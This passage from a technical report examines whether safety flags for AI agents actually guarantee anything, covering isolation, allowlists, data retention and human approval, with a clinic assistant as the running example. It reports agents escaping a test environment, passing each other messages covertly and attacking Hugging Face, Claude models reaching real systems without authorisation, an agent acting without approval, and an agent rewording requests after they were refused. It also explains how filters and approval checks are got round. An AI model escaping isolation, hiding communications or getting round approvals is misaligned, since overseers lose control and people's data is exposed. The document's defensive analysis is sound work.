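In OpenAI's case, the escape through a package registry described earlier, the flag was true but insufficient. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the test environment had no direct internet access and could use the network only to install packages. But the registry had its own internet access for downloading packages, and the agents exploited a flaw in it. The operators had also meant to isolate the agents from one another, but an agent could leave messages in the registry using only the permissions needed to install packages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), an outside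 inquiry into the incident, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the registry, and that about 700 went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. Every prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but this was false because a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In its first report, in July, Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with the partner that built the exercises. The prompts also did not specify which systems were in scope. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it was reachable from the exercise network and had the same name as the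 fictional target. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

An engineer can catch a false isolation flag by trying to reach an outside address from within the environment before each run. At OpenAI, this test would have found nothing wrong. The engineer would also have needed to check what each permitted service could reach and who else could read what an agent left there. The internet access depended on a software flaw that the supplier could repair. The agents could exchange messages without any such flaw, so they were isolated from each other only as long as they did not use a path that was open to them.

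Lee and Lee cite OpenAI's finding that the instructions and software around its released products can cut models' measured tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had left these protections out of the tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude took unauthorised actions on the live internet in a separate test by AISI. That incident did not involve a failed isolation flag, because the testers had deliberately given Claude access.

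### Why an allowlist does not limit what is sent

Most useful agents need some network access, so operators often use an *allowlist*, a list of the addresses an agent may contact. When a program tries to connect, a filter checks the site's name against the list and allows or refuses the connection. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code warns that its filter, which works this way, does not examine the contents of encrypted connections by default. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolation, gives the same warning about its own filter.

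An allowlist therefore restricts who can receive data directly, but not what they receive. If the clinic's assistant may contact a health-information site, the filter will pass a request for the site's page on knee scans, and it will also pass a request with a patient's whole record attached. The site's owner can read either request. The allowlist can support a guarantee of secrecy only if the clinic would be willing to give a patient's record to every site on the list.

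Data sent to a permitted site may also reach people other than the site's owner. Anthropic and Docker both warn that allowing a site as broad as GitHub can let data be stolen, since outsiders have accounts there too. The agents in Glow's report published their screenshots on GitHub, which few software companies could leave off their lists of permitted sites. A permitted site may also forward a request to one that is not on the list, and if the filter checks only the first address, the data goes there too. If a filter relies on software to name its own destination, the software can in some cases give a false name.

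OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a narrower check that applies to the full web address, not just the site's name. A separate crawler, with no access to users' conversations, records addresses it finds on the public web, and an agent may fetch these automatically. For any other address, the agent must look for an alternative or the user must decide, after a warning that the link may contain information from the conversation. The crawler is unlikely to have recorded an address the model has just composed from a patient's record, so the check blocks the most direct leak through a web-fetch tool.

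OpenAI claims only that this check prevents an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself. The check does not make the fetched page trustworthy. The choice among known addresses can still reveal a little information, as the example of 1,024 approved pages showed, and the check does not cover the body of an e-mail or the text sent to a translation service.

A filter that decrypts and reads the traffic would cover more, and Anthropic suggests one to customers who need stronger protection. But this filter has to recognise a patient's data however the model has worded or encoded it. The text filter for database queries has the same weakness, though it has a much smaller range of possible texts to handle.

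Lee and Lee found a similar limit when they restricted data by field. When only a prompt protected the sensitive fields, those fields reached the model in all 105 cases. When software enforced the restriction on each tool call, the fields reached the model in none of 105 cases. However, sensitive values stored outside the named fields still reached it in all 7 cases that tested this. For example, a clinic that hides the diagnosis field will still expose a diagnosis that a doctor has typed into a general note.

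An allowlist may also cover fewer tools than its name suggests. In Claude Code, the list of allowed sites applies to shell commands that run in the *sandbox*, the restricted environment described earlier, but not to the agent's own web-fetch tool or to tool servers on the same machine. If a missing component prevents the sandbox from starting, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it, so the setting that enables the sandbox can be on when no sandbox is running. Administrators can make the program refuse to start instead. A safety case that relies on the sandbox should require this option and a test run from inside the sandbox. Even then, any setup that allows outgoing traffic can leak data the agent can read, according to Anthropic's guide to these environments.

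### The clinic's scope flag

The clinic group's start-up program checks that the database returns records from only one clinic. Whether this holds regardless of what the model outputs depends on how the clinic is chosen. If the assistant passes the clinic's name to a tool, and its account can access every clinic in the group, the model makes the choice. The flag might then show only that each query names a single clinic, which would be true even if successive queries named different ones.

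Suppose instead that the start-up program issues a signed credential for one clinic, the assistant can't alter it, and the database engine applies it to every table. The engineer still has to check the connected tables. Patients move and attend more than one clinic, so the group probably has a shared patient register, like the hotels' guest register. Without that check, a query for this clinic's appointments could also return another clinic's notes.

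Even then, a scope of one clinic is too broad for most of the assistant's work. To move a patient's appointment, the assistant needs to read only her record and the free slots. If the clinic has 8,000 patients, the credential also lets the model read the other 7,999 records. An opponent in the model's place could tell her another patient's diagnosis, and the scope flag would still be true.

The clinic could instead open each session with a credential that covers only the patient who has logged in. A separate tool could return free slots without showing who has booked the others. The assistant could not then read the neighbour's record, so the safety case would no longer need to assume that the model won't disclose it. Some requests need a wider scope, such as a mother's request to move her child's appointment. The login system should grant that scope by checking the clinic's list of guardians,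 because the model's only evidence is the message, and anyone can claim to be a parent.

People take the original flag to guarantee that the assistant's work affects only this clinic's patients. That guarantee fails simply because the e-mail tool can write to anyone, whatever the database's scope. The assistant could send a wrong appointment time to another clinic's patient without reading any of that clinic's records.

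With the narrower credential, the flag could mean that every patient record the database returns in this session belongs to the patient who logged in, or to someone for whom the clinic lists her as guardian. This holds whatever the model writes, as long as the login and the list are correct. The credential does not stop the assistant from sending the patient's own record to a website, a translation company or a stranger.

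## Judging a no-retention setting

The clinic relies on its no-retention flag to limit how long others keep the data its assistant sends them, because restricting what the assistant can read doesn't control this. The setting behind the flag is only a contract term with one company, the model provider, though people take it to guarantee that no copy of a patient's data remains outside the clinic group. A reviewer has to find out what the provider has agreed not to keep, and then where else the assistant puts the same data.

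### What providers mean by zero retention

Providers usually call the setting *zero data retention*. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes it as a promise not to retain prompts or model responses after processing a request.

By default, OpenAI stores two kinds of data from businesses that connect their software to its models. *Abuse monitoring logs*, which it uses to investigate misuse, can contain prompts and responses and last for up to 30 days. *Application state* is the data a feature needs to keep to work, such as an uploaded file. Zero retention removes customers' content from the logs, but removes application state only for some features.

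Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists feature by feature what its own setting covers. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* gives customers a series of actions to take, such as putting `store = false` in every call to its Interactions interface, which otherwise stores the conversation. Each company leaves gaps:

| Provider | Features that can store data even if the customer has zero retention |
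|---|---|
| OpenAI | Conversations, agents, files, searchable document stores and batches of requests (until the customer deletes them) |
| Anthropic | Uploaded files and hosted agents' transcripts (until the customer deletes them), batches (29 days), code that runs on Anthropic's machines (up to 30 days) |
| Google Cloud | Google Search queries (up to 3 days), the Deep Research agent (7 days), prompts and answers that use Google Maps (30 days) |

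Providers can keep some content despite a no-retention setting, whichever feature is used. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material. Anthropic may keep data if the law requires it, and may keep a session's inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag the session. These systems might mistakenly flag a session in which a patient asks about a dangerous dose of a medicine.

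A customer can use features that the no-retention arrangement excludes without noticing, because those features usually keep working. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on its software to block them. For example, older versions of its web-fetch tool qualify for zero retention, but the February 2026 version and later ones do not by default, because they filter pages by running code on Anthropic's machines. If the clinic used this tool, a routine upgrade would mean that the arrangement no longer covered its requests, even though the flag was still set to true.

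Anthropic designed its separate arrangement for US health data as an alternative to zero retention. Its enforcement is stronger, because it rejects requests that use most of the excluded features. But its promise about storage is weaker, because it lets Anthropic retain data under safeguards such as encryption and audit logs.

The model can also affect what the provider keeps. If a developer has turned on Google Search, the model writes the queries that Google stores. A query about preparing for a knee scan reveals little about the patient, but the model could add the patient's name and date of birth. A model that can run code on the provider's machines could save a whole record there as a file. In the worst-case test, each feature adds a premise about the model, which the clinic can remove by switching the feature off.

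### Which account and which model

The clinic's start-up program reads the setting for the whole account, which may not be the setting that applies to the assistant. OpenAI lets a customer turn the setting off for individual projects. Anthropic lets a customer turn on 30-day retention for one workspace while the others keep zero retention. The clinic should check the setting for the project or workspace that the assistant's key belongs to. With Anthropic, a person can confirm the retention period on a settings page.

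Google Cloud has a command that lets software read its cache setting. The reply shows whether the platform caches data only in memory, also on disk, or not at all. By default, some Gemini models can leave cached data on disk for up to 24 hours. A start-up program could check that caching is off before continuing, but the clinic would learn nothing from this check about stored search queries or conversations.

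The model's name doesn't determine the retention terms either, because a company may sell the same model through several services. Google's *Abuse monitoring* gives a retention period of 55 days for prompts and responses sent through the Gemini API. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* allows Google to log a prompt for up to 90 days if its classifiers find it suspicious, but exempts customers with a master agreement by default. If a customer uses Claude Fable or GPT Astra through Google Cloud, Google logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days, unless the model's developer approves an exemption.

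Logging defaults also change. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes logs that developers own and can switch off. For the most common kind of call, Google turns these logs on by default only in projects created on or after 26 October 2026. A clinic that copied its settings into a new project that November could have started keeping logs that its old project did not.

### Monitoring that needs stored data

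In June 2026 Anthropic began retaining prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one works, and a filter that discards each request after checking it will miss the pattern. By default no employee can read the retained conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can read those that automated systems flag.

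This policy could make the clinic's flag misleading. If an account has the older form of zero retention, a request to Claude Fable 5 fails with a message that the customer must enable data retention. A developer who wants the better model can clear the error by opening a workspace with 30-day retention. The account-wide zero-retention setting stays on, so the start-up program would still find the flag true, even though Anthropic would keep for 30 days every record the assistant read in the new workspace.

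Many businesses in regulated industries struggled to use models on these terms, and the providers responded by moving the stored data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes monitoring that works on data in the customer's own cloud storage, and OpenAI's Private Safety Processing can do the same. For a restricted version of Gemini 4 Argon, Google Cloud keeps logs in the customer's environment for up to 30 days and considers this consistent with zero retention for customers with master agreements.

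Under these schemes, zero retention now means only that the provider does not hold the data or cannot have its staff read it, so the data may still be stored. This may be enough for the clinic, whose guarantee concerns copies outside the group. But the clinic then has another store of patient data to protect. It also has to watch for notices from its provider, since OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for zero retention for particular customers with written notice.

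### A court order to keep deleted data

A court can order a provider to keep data that it promised to delete. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's outputs as evidence. On 13 May 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

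In January, Wang refused a request for wholesale preservation and asked whether OpenAI could instead separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI had not said whether it would preserve that data without an order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that a more senior judge, Sidney Stein, rejected the company's challenge to the preservation order in June.

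According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and businesses that used OpenAI's API without a zero-retention agreement. It did not cover the version for universities or ChatGPT Enterprise, which the court excluded two weeks later. It also did not affect customers of the zero-retention services, because OpenAI had stored nothing from them to preserve.

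The two sides later agreed to end the order. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new data as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to dozens of listed web domains, wherever their users were.

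ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 news publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI, which they accuse of hiding and destroying evidence. Accusations like this give a company in litigation a reason to keep more data than it says it will in its policy.

If the clinic had used OpenAI's API under ordinary terms in June 2025, OpenAI would have kept its text under a legal hold, despite having promised to delete it after 30 days. With a zero-retention contract, there would have been no stored text to hold. This is a strong argument for the setting, but it applies only to data that the provider never stores. OpenAI stores uploaded files, batches and agents' data even with zero retention, so a similar hold could cover them.

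### The copies of one patient's record

A provider's no-retention promise covers only the provider's own copies, even if the provider keeps it. Suppose a clinic has given its assistant a notes file so that patients don't have to repeat themselves. A patient who speaks little English asks how to prepare for her scan on Thursday and whether she could come earlier.

The assistant reads the patient's record and fetches a web page about her type of scan. It sends the advice and a few details to the translation service, then emails her the translation. It saves a note about her scan and her language, and proposes a new time with an explanation for the receptionist. Nobody has attacked the assistant, and every step helps the patient.

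| Copy | Who holds it | What determines how long it lasts | Did the model choose to make it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record text in the prompt | The model provider, while it answers | The no-retention setting | Only by asking to read the record |
| Data for misuse monitoring | The provider or the clinic | The terms for that model | No |
| Log of tool calls | The clinic | The clinic's logging settings | No, but it wrote the text in the calls |
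| Entry in the notes file | The clinic | Nothing, unless the clinic sets an expiry date | Yes |
| Address of the web page about the scan | The website's owner | The owner's policy | Yes |
| Text for translation | The translation company | That company's terms | Yes |
| E-mail to the patient | The clinic's and the patient's e-mail suppliers | Two sets of mailbox settings | Yes |
| Explanation for the receptionist | The clinic's booking program | The booking program's settings | Yes |

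The no-retention setting determines what happens to the copy in the prompt and may affect the monitoring data. It has no effect on the five copies the model made, three of which are outside the clinic group. OpenAI tells customers that data sent to an MCP server falls under that server's own retention policy. Anthropic excludes outside tools and websites from its no-retention setting, and warns that a website may keep the addresses Anthropic's fetch tool requests.

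The setting is narrow because it doesn't cover data kept in the customer's own storage. Anthropic lists its memory tool, which lets a model save notes between sessions, as fully eligible for zero retention because the notes go into the customer's storage, not Anthropic's. That suits a clinic that wants to control its data, but "eligible" doesn't mean that the tool leaves nothing behind.

The notes file can also undermine the scope flag. A credential may limit a session to one patient's records, but it does not stop the assistant from opening a file of notes about everyone it has helped. The clinic would need a separate file for each patient, with ordinary software choosing which one to open.

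The no-retention setting can support a claim such as "the provider does not store this project's prompts and responses after answering, apart from content that it flags or that the law requires it to keep". This claim holds whatever the model writes, as long as the clinic has switched off the excluded features and uses a model that the setting covers. The guarantee that no copy remains outside the clinic group is false in this example, even though the model behaved well.

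### Keeping protected fields away from the model

The model can't copy data that it never receives. Lee and Lee of Korea Trade Network tested this with certificates of origin, which record where goods were made. An agreement between two firms allowed an agent to see most of a certificate but not the identities of the exporter, the recipient and the producer. In one condition, the agent received this restriction as text in its prompt. In another, software compiled the restriction into a rule on the tool call, and a gateway removed the protected fields from each result before the agent received it.

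Lee and Lee checked at the gateway whether a protected value was on its way to the model. No model ran in this part of the experiment. The 105 failures with the prompt alone therefore follow from the design and do not show disobedience, since an instruction can affect what a model does with a value only after the value arrives. The compiled rule had 0 failures in 105 cases. This is closer to a real test, because the software had to derive the right rule and leave the permitted fields intact, but the result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3.5%.

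They also tried hiding forbidden tools from the agent, which can prevent unauthorised calls. This made no difference, because the agreement permitted the one tool involved and that tool's results contained the protected values.

Lee and Lee then put live models behind the same gateway, in nine configurations. With the duty in the prompt, protected values reached the model in all 439 calls, half of which were ordinary requests. The models disclosed a value in 56 of 219 answers to adversarial requests. One small open model gave 47 of those 56 answers, and three configurations gave none. A reviewer who tested only the answers would have passed these three, although they had also received the values. That matters for retention because a hosted model's provider receives the values too, and the model can write them elsewhere. With the compiled rule, no protected value reached a model, and the success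 rate on ordinary requests stayed at 219 of 220.

Even a refusal can create a copy of protected data. In a separate set of 895 adversarial trials with prompts alone, 52 answers contained a protected value. In 27 of them, the model declined the request but quoted the value in its refusal, so anyone who logged the refusals would also have stored the data.

The 7 cases in which values outside the named fields got past the compiled rule were among 16 harder ones, where a protected value appeared in free text, in a scanned image or as a fragment, or could be worked out from permitted fields. The researchers could not judge the other 9 with their text search. Lee and Lee did not measure how common such documents are in trade, but medical records contain a lot of free text, so a clinic should expect many of them.

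A compiled rule would work for requests to move an appointment, since the assistant doesn't need the diagnosis field to handle them. It would not work for the patient's question about preparing for her scan, because the assistant has to know which scan she is having.

### Why nobody can confirm a later deletion at the time of transfer

When data has to leave the clinic, a contract often requires the recipient to delete it later. For example, the translation company might agree to delete each text within 30 days. A runtime monitor can use only what has already happened, so at the moment of transfer it cannot distinguish a company that will delete the text from one that will keep it. The start-up program can confirm that the company has promised to delete the text or that its deletion setting is on today, but neither guarantees that the text will be deleted.

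The preservation order is a real example. On 1 May 2025, a business using OpenAI's API on ordinary terms could have correctly confirmed that OpenAI deleted inputs and outputs after 30 days. Twelve days later the court forbade the deletion, which the business could not have foreseen from any check on 1 May.

Waiting until the thirtieth day would give the clinic only limited evidence of deletion, and by then it would be too late to withhold the text. Even if the company no longer returned the text on request, a copy might remain in a backup, a log or an employee's download. Finding a copy would prove a breach, but an outsider who found none could not be sure that none existed.

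Lee and Lee describe the same difficulty in systems that exchange data between firms. The software can allow or block a transfer, but it cannot control what happens to the data afterwards. Firms accept this because the recipient is an organisation that has signed a contract and can be sued. An agent is not a party to the contract and may pass the data to other agents the sender has never heard of.

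The sender has more control if the data stays on a system the sender runs. Lee and Lee tested seven stored results that had passed their expiry dates. All seven were still readable without enforcement, but none were when a gateway applied the dates. The gateway checks the date whenever someone tries to read a result, so enforcement doesn't depend on predicting what a recipient will do. But the gateway can't take back text that a model copied elsewhere before the date.

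Withdrawing an agent's access works similarly, as long as the software checks for a withdrawal before every action. In Lee and Lee's tests, this check stopped the agent 34 milliseconds after the withdrawal and added about 20 milliseconds to each tool call. Reusing each decision for five seconds removed almost all of the added delay but let the agent take 99 more actions after the withdrawal. A version that read the agreement but not the separate register of withdrawals was still approving actions when the test ended after 30 seconds.

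The clinic could apply this to translation by running the software on its own machines. It would then be responsible for deleting the text, including from logs and backups, but its engineers could check each of those places instead of relying on another company's promise.

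## Judging a human-approval condition

The clinic's fourth flag is true when the booking program rejects every change that lacks a receptionist's approval. An engineer can confirm this by submitting a change without approval. But people take the flag to guarantee that a person has understood and agreed to every change. No one can confirm that from a log, because the entry looks the same whether the receptionist compared the proposal with the patient's message or pressed the button while answering the phone.

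### What an approval record can establish

A well-built approval step supports the narrower claim that no appointment changes through the booking program unless a receptionist has approved that exact change. For this to hold whatever the model writes, the assistant must be unable to press the approval button itself, and the program must carry out only the proposal the receptionist saw. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) compare this with European rules for remote payments, under which a payer's approval is valid only for the amount and payee the payer saw.

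A reviewer also has to find out who or what gives the approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check in which a model decides whether each risky action may go ahead. In August this check replaced most permission prompts for new sessions on the company's individual and team plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), an automated check of this kind is often the only alternative that commercial agents offer to asking the user, and the user may have little or no control over it. A log entry that reads "approved" may therefore mean that a person, a model or a standing rule allowed the action. A supplier's read-only hint can also prevent the approval request from appearing.

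### When people carry out the advice

An assistant that only gives advice can still cause any change that its readers are able and willing to make. A supplier who claims that such an assistant needs no approval step because it cannot act is confusing permission with authority.

In March 2026 an engineer at Meta posted a technical question on an internal forum. A colleague used an AI agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted an answer without the colleague's approval, as The Information first reported. An employee then followed the advice, exposing large amounts of company data to engineers who were not authorised to see it. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, the exposure lasted over two hours, and Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data.

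The agent contributed only text, and a person made the change. An approval step for forum posts would have helped only if the colleague had noticed that the advice was wrong.

### An agent that cannot approve can still influence

Lee and Lee express this difference as a proposition and a remark. In their design, an agent drafts the policies that determine which data one firm shares with another, and a person decides whether to publish them. Let M be the published policies together with the register that classifies each data field by sensitivity. They assume four things:

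- Publishing is not among the agent's possible actions.
- Publishing requires an approval token from a separate service.
- No finite sequence of the agent's actions produces such a token.
- Every agreement between firms takes its terms from the policy that the provider has stored.

No sequence of the agent's actions changes M, because the design has removed the only operation the agent could use to change it. Lee and Lee add in a remark that M may still change as a consequence of what the agent does, since a person reads its draft and publishes it. They warn against treating the proposition as a security guarantee, because it covers only the smaller part of the system.

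The researchers tested how much could pass through the open half with 90 edits to an example agreement about certificates of origin. For each edit, software evaluated 344,512 possible requests before and after the change. Seventy-five of the edits changed who could obtain what, or weakened a duty such as anonymising names. The researchers then checked whether an automatic comparison of the old and new policy texts would flag the edits for closer review.

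Six of the 75 edits changed only a field's sensitivity class, for example by relabelling the recipient's identity as a public trade fact. The comparison passed all six because the policy's text had not changed. But the duty to anonymise identities now covered two fields instead of three, and the system would grant up to 80 requests that it had previously refused. To a person, such an edit looks like a corrected label. A stricter checker that flags every change of classification caught all six.

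The other 69 effective edits did change the policy text. The checker passed 33 of them when it applied its rules as literally worded. Under a broader reading of the same rules, it passed none, but it also flagged all 15 edits that had no effect. Lee and Lee constructed these edits themselves, so the counts show that such edits can get through, but not how often they would. A flag only sends the draft to two human approvers, and nobody measured whether they would catch the problem.

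The approvers' time is limited too. Lee and Lee simulated a central team in which each person can review 20 drafts per period. With the stricter checker, the team needed one approver for every 20 to 138 participating organisations, depending on how often they submitted drafts and how many drafts were new policies. For 5,000 organisations at the lowest submission rate, it would need 37 to 50 approvers. The formula counts one review per draft, but the design sends flagged drafts to two people, so the team could need up to twice as many. With fewer approvers, either the queue grows or people approve drafts without reading them.

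### How persuasive models are

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with elite debaters and professional canvassers. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The 56 debaters, 4 of them world champions, chose the topics and averaged eight paid hours of preparation. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than the canvassers.

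In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while the model Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Covert persuasion in everyday use had much less effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for their own purposes. After four weeks, they instructed some people's chatbots to argue against the user's view on a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, which is compatible with no effect. A more sensitive three-question index did show a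 small shift. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved support by 21 points.

The gap exists partly because the covert chatbot rarely had a chance to raise the subject. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject at all. Its remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation. More frequent exposure didn't make the remarks more effective.

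Neither experiment lets us predict how often a receptionist would approve a harmful change. An approval request gives the assistant a chance to persuade that the covert chatbot lacked, since the receptionist has to look at each proposal. But a one-line note resembles the covert chatbot's passing remarks more than it resembles a 14-minute discussion. Much of the AI systems' advantage in the debating experiment came from volume. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they did no better than coached debaters, though they were still very persuasive.

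A receptionist can also check a proposal against the patient's record, whereas no record settles whether a policy is good. But the record protects patients only if the receptionist checks it. Participants in the debating experiment could barely tell when a persuader was giving them false information. Their sense that the persuader had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of claims that were false. The effect on opinion fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, but this doesn't help here because an approval takes effect at once.

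In both experiments, the researchers instructed the models to persuade, so the results matter most for the worst-case test, where an opponent writes the note. They undermine the assumption that sensible people would notice an attempt to persuade them and resist it. For ordinary operation, direct evidence about approvals is more useful.

### How often people notice a bad request

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Its earlier account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A high rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most requests are probably harmless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which interviewed software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. To find out whether people are paying attention, researchers have to test them with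 requests that a careful person would refuse.

In a coding exercise with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people with no software background to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of e-mail, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 programmers work with a coding agent whose output sometimes contained a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal.

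A 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues is the closest to clinical practice. In it, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and 4 of the drafts contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The medical reference service epocrates reports how many of the erroneous drafts the physicians sent unedited.

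| Source | What the reviewers let through | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A dangerous command | 910 of 1,053 (86%) |
| Yan, approval of every action | An action that the user had not requested | 96 of 238 (40%) |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | A hidden defect in code | 43 of 71 (61%) |
| Biro and colleagues | A faulty reply to a patient, entirely unedited | 35% to 45% |

These rates measure different things and shouldn't be ranked. Anthropic's testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would have done them little harm, and the company published the result to justify replacing manual approval. Some of the unrequested actions in Yan's experiment were mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 people allowed. Without that action, the approval rate falls to 32%. But 12 of the 34 let the assistant permanently delete a work timesheet, and 12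 let it read private messages. All but one of the physicians sent at least one reply that contained an error, according to the magazine Medical Economics.

Asking approvers whether they are sure would not solve the problem. In 34 of the 43 cases where programmers missed the hidden defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A recent failure made them more alert, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Eleven cases are too few for a precise estimate.

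### Can better approval requests fix this?

These results might only show that today's approval requests are bad. Approval might work better if requests were rare, showed exactly what will happen, included information that doesn't come from the agent, and also went to a second reviewer. All four measures are worth having, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

**Showing the exact action.** Many prompts display a command and leave the user to work out its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found uninformative prompts in 31 of them. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models, but no people, as approvers. The models caught 98% of attacks when trusted software described the action and 30% when the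 agent described it. In Yan's experiment, the prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, but people still approved 40% of the unrequested actions.

Reviewers may catch more dangerous commands if they are asked for approval less often. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Too many prompts also lead people to switch them off, which contributed to 80 of the 290 file incidents. An operator can reduce the number of prompts by confining the agent to a sandbox and letting it act freely there. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. But fewer prompts don't make approval reliable, since testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

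In another of Yan's conditions, people set rules in advance and then saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them, compared with 40% among people who saw every prompt. The comparison shows that reducing the number of prompts is not enough to make people refuse more. It does not establish that fewer prompts made them careless, because their own rules determined which actions they saw.

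**Independent information.** The automated reviewer in Claude Code reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. The reviewer performed worse when Anthropic also gave it the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls. Without them, it still missed 17% of 52 real cases of an agent exceeding what its user wanted. In most of the missed cases, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

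The best evidence about people comes from Dissanayake and colleagues. Programmers readily found the defect when separate tests failed and a comment named the fault. The same tests missed the hidden defects, so an independent source helps only if it covers what went wrong.

A second reviewer helps if they catch what the first one misses. Two testers who each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands would together catch about 25% if their mistakes were unrelated, and fewer if each relied on the other. Lee and Lee's design sends flagged drafts to two approvers, but they have no data on how well this works.

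The second reviewer could also be a model. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of the 116 that it missed. If the two had made unrelated mistakes, the testers would have caught about 16, so people and the model tended to miss the same commands. Together they stopped just under 90%, a large improvement on people alone, but a guarantee that relies on the automated check depends on how a second model behaves. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

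### The clinic's approval flag

The clinic can help its receptionists make better-informed decisions without changing the assistant. The booking program should show the patient's name, the appointment type, and the old and new times, all taken from its own records, beside the patient's message asking for the change. A receptionist can then see when a patient who asked for a later appointment is about to get an earlier one.

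This screen should not show the assistant's free-text note, because it is the only part of the request that an adversary could use to argue for a change, such as deleting an allergy from a record. If staff need a reason for the change, the assistant could choose one from a short list.

Suppose receptionists check urgent appointments carefully and routine ones only briefly. If the assistant supplies the label, it can mark a follow-up after a biopsy as routine, much as the six reclassifications in Lee and Lee's test removed protection without changing the policy. The clinician who ordered the appointment should supply the label.

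Refusals need enforcement as well. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent carried on with a different approach. The booking program should therefore block a refused change, even if the assistant rewords it, until a staff member reopens the request.

With these measures, the clinic can state that, whatever the model does, no appointment changes through the booking program unless a logged-in receptionist has approved that exact change on a screen the assistant did not write. The stronger guarantee, that a person has understood and agreed to every change, still depends on the assistant seldom proposing wrong changes and on receptionists catching enough of them. The clinic has no evidence that its receptionists catch enough until it tests them, and an attacker would choose the changes they are most likely to miss.

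The flag also doesn't cover the assistant's e-mails and replies. A reply that persuades a patient to stop taking a medicine changes her treatment, even though the assistant has submitted nothing for approval.

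## Enforcing the guarantee outside the model

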